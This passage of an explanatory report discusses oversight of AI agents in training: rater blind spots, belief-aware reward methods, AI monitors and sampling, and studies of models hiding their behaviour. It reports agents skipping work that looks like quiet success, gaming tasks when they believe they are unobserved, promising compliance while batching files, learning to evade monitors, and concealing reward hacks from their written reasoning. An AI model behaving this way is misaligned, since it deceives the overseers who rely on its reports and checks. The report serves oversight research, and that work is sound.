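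Too much suspicion also causes problems. In a second example, the agent installs NumPy, a Python software package, and a successful installation normally leaves no message. The agent can also produce a long, detailed log that the user would rather not see. The values are the same as before, except that a success with the long log is worth 7. The quiet installation is truly best, at 2 points against 1.5.

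But raters can't tell a quiet success from a skipped task. If they put the chance that silence means success above about 19%, training favours skipping the work; below that, it favours the long log. Training never favours the quiet installation, because skipping always produces silence, while a real attempt sometimes produces an error.

Lang and colleagues ran both examples with simulated raters, and the policies switched behaviour almost exactly where the theory predicted. But the simulations involve only a handful of possible actions and don't show how often large models learn such habits.

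### Correcting for what raters believe

If a developer knew what raters believed they saw, it could treat their approval as a judgment of that rather than of what the AI actually did. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) applies this idea to the robot hand. A rater who approves because the ball seems to be in the hand has given good evidence that grasping is desirable, and training could then reward real grasps.

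In four simulated tests of the installation examples, a method that accounted for the rater's beliefs found the best action three times, while ordinary RLHF never did. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck. The method failed in the remaining test because a successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so it was impossible to infer from the ratings how much the rater minded the suppression.

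Lang and Forré describe a rater's beliefs in terms of a few features, because nobody can write down what a rater believes about every possible trajectory. In one example, a rater judges four programs by their validity, simplicity, syntax errors and security vulnerabilities. One program has a vulnerability that the rater misses, and the others have none. The ratings therefore contain no information about vulnerabilities, and they fit a reward that favours them and one that penalises them equally well.

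Adding a fifth program with a vulnerability that the rater does notice solves the problem, even though the rater still misses the other one. The developer has to know what the rater noticed in each program, though. Lang and Forré suggest using a large AI model to represent the rater's beliefs, but their work is theoretical and doesn't test the idea.

Leike suggested that developers create examples with known faults by adding a flaw to an agent's trajectory. Developers may not know how good the original was, but the altered copy is very likely worse, so they know which of the two raters should prefer. Leike warned that it is hard to make planted flaws resemble natural ones. Raters who learn to spot planted flaws may still miss the kind that agents produce.

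### How developers divide the work

Judging only the finished product takes raters the least time. They can open the spreadsheet or try the program, though the experts in OpenAI's GDPval test still needed more than an hour for each comparison. This method suits tasks where the product contains everything that matters. Raters would miss an agent copying private data to an outside server while making an excellent spreadsheet.

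Developers can also have people read a sample of trajectories, but the agent must not be able to predict which ones. *Why do models task game* reports that DeepSeek v4 Pro's beliefs about oversight and the grader's ability influenced whether the model gamed a task. If a model can tell when people will read its work, the work they read may look better than the rest.

An AI monitor can read every trajectory, summarise it and direct people to suspicious passages. Suppose a monitor reads the 10,000 trajectories in the earlier example and flags 80% of the faulty ones and 2% of the others. People then read about 216 trajectories, 16 of them faulty. Even if they notice the fault only half the time, they should find about eight cases. A random sample of similar size had an 18% chance of turning up at least one.

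That advantage depends on the monitor detecting the fault. If it flags none of the 20 faulty tasks, people who read only flagged trajectories will miss them all, so they should also read some unflagged ones. The fact-checking experiments also suggest that a summary should cite the exact lines in the log and let readers reach their own verdict.

Penalising the faults that reviewers catch may not be enough to discourage them. If people read 2% of trajectories and notice half of the faults in them, they catch 1% of all faults. An agent that gains one point from a forbidden shortcut would still benefit on average unless the penalty were more than 100 points. A larger penalty could discourage faults that reviewers miss only because they didn't read the trajectory, but not faults that they can't recognise.

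Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues that rewarding agents for success and penalising them for detected violations has a basic flaw, because further training can make an agent better at evading the monitor. Safety may therefore get worse as training continues. A better monitor helps, but Baum thinks it leads to a contest in which even one loss may be unacceptable for developers. Baum analyses incentives and doesn't estimate how quickly real agents learn to evade monitors. The argument also applies less to random checks by people, since an agent can't influence which trajectories they check.

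Staff also supervise the training run as a whole. They watch charts of average reward, trajectory length and tool use, and they read examples from successive saved copies of the policy. A sudden jump in reward may mean the policy has learned something useful or has found a fault in the grader, and usually someone has to read trajectories to find out which. Staff can then pause the run, repair the reward and restart from an earlier copy. Stopping early helps because, in a small experiment by Wolf and colleagues, policies that had over-optimised usually failed to recover even with a better reward model.

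Charts can show that a habit is spreading without showing why. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. If the method proves reliable in large runs, staff could correct the part of the reward that causes a habit instead of penalising it wherever they notice it.

### What raters can tell from an agent's own account

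Reading an agent's messages without its tool calls is quicker than reading the whole trajectory, but it may not show whether the agent followed instructions. Shin (2026) tested this in *The Compliance Gap* with tasks where the method mattered. In one, an AI system had to check 50 files by opening each one individually, as an auditor might require.

When simply asked to follow the procedure, none of six models did so in any of 60 sessions. In all ten of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4 promised to follow the procedure and then processed the files in a batch. When the prompt explicitly forbade batch reading, four of the models obeyed in at least 90% of sessions, while Llama 3.3 obeyed in 10% and GPT-4o never did. All six models are well behind current ones, so these rates are weak evidence about today's agents.

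Shin then recruited ten non-experts to judge 29 matched pairs of sessions from the text alone. One rater turned out to have information about the tool calls, so the main result covers the other nine. The model had followed its instructions in 15 of the items, and the majority of raters recognised none of them. Agreement among the raters was slightly better than chance (Fleiss's kappa of 0.13).

The study is very small. With 15 items, a true success rate of 10% would produce no successes about one time in five. Nine people guessing at random would probably have got a few items right, so these raters may have shared a wrong idea of what an obedient answer looks like. Better instructions might have corrected that.

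AI judges that saw the same text were right 40% to 53% of the time on average, and 60% at best, compared with about 33% for guessing among three answers. These preliminary figures cover all 29 items, so they aren't directly comparable with the human result. A program that checked the tool calls was right at least 95% of the time. Shin also offers a proof that text alone can't fully reveal what a model did. The proof is correct but limited, since the text can still contain clues, and the AI judges seem to have used some.

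Raters should see the tool calls, or a program should check them wherever the instruction is precise enough. Raters can do much better when they can see the relevant material, as unaided raters did with detailed unsafe plans in the study by Shi and colleagues.

The models' compliance also varied with the task. They followed an instruction to record a reason for each decision in 97% of sessions, but followed one to mask personal data before analysing it in only 4%. Shin attributes the difference to RLHF rewarding detailed, helpful text and not the order of an agent's actions. This explanation fits the theory of Lang and colleagues, but Shin didn't test it by varying the reward in training.

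### Why developers avoid penalising written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this can be the most informative part of a trajectory. For example, an agent may write that the tests are too hard to pass, so it will change them. If a developer penalises such statements, the policy can avoid the penalty either by no longer cheating or by cheating without writing about it.

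Google saw the second result in a small training run that wasn't part of any production model. Training in that run acted directly on the model's written reasoning. Over the run, features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in the model's solutions, while terms related to hacking became 61% less common in its reasoning. The share of reward hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. These figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

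If those features track the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. The number the model mentioned would have fallen from about 89 to 80, and the number it didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46. Someone who relied on the written reasoning would have seen a slight drop in hacking when it had risen by about a quarter.

In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking at a roughly constant rate. This supports Google's conclusion that direct pressure on the reasoning made the model mention its hacks less often. But the evidence comes from a single small run that Google analysed afterwards, and a large model might respond more or less strongly. Developers still have good reason not to penalise written reasoning, because a penalty could hide cheating without reducing it.

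Staff could detect by hand a rise from 11% to 36% in the share of hacks that the model doesn't mention in its reasoning. Comparing about 45 confirmed hacks from the start of a run with 45 from the end would give them an 80% chance of noticing it. They would have to find the hacks by examining the solutions, because searching the reasoning would turn up only the ones the model mentioned.

A model's reasoning stays more informative when training doesn't penalise it, but it may still be dishonest or incomplete. Baum argues that rewarding only results can favour motivated reasoning, in which a model finds reasons why a rule doesn't apply. Cheng points out that Gemini models are unusually good at controlling what they write in their reasoning when asked to, so in principle they could leave things out.

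Some models may also do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra model uses a technique called recurrent depth, which lets it work partly outside the usual step-by-step reasoning. Raters would have to supervise that part of the work through the agent's actions and their results.
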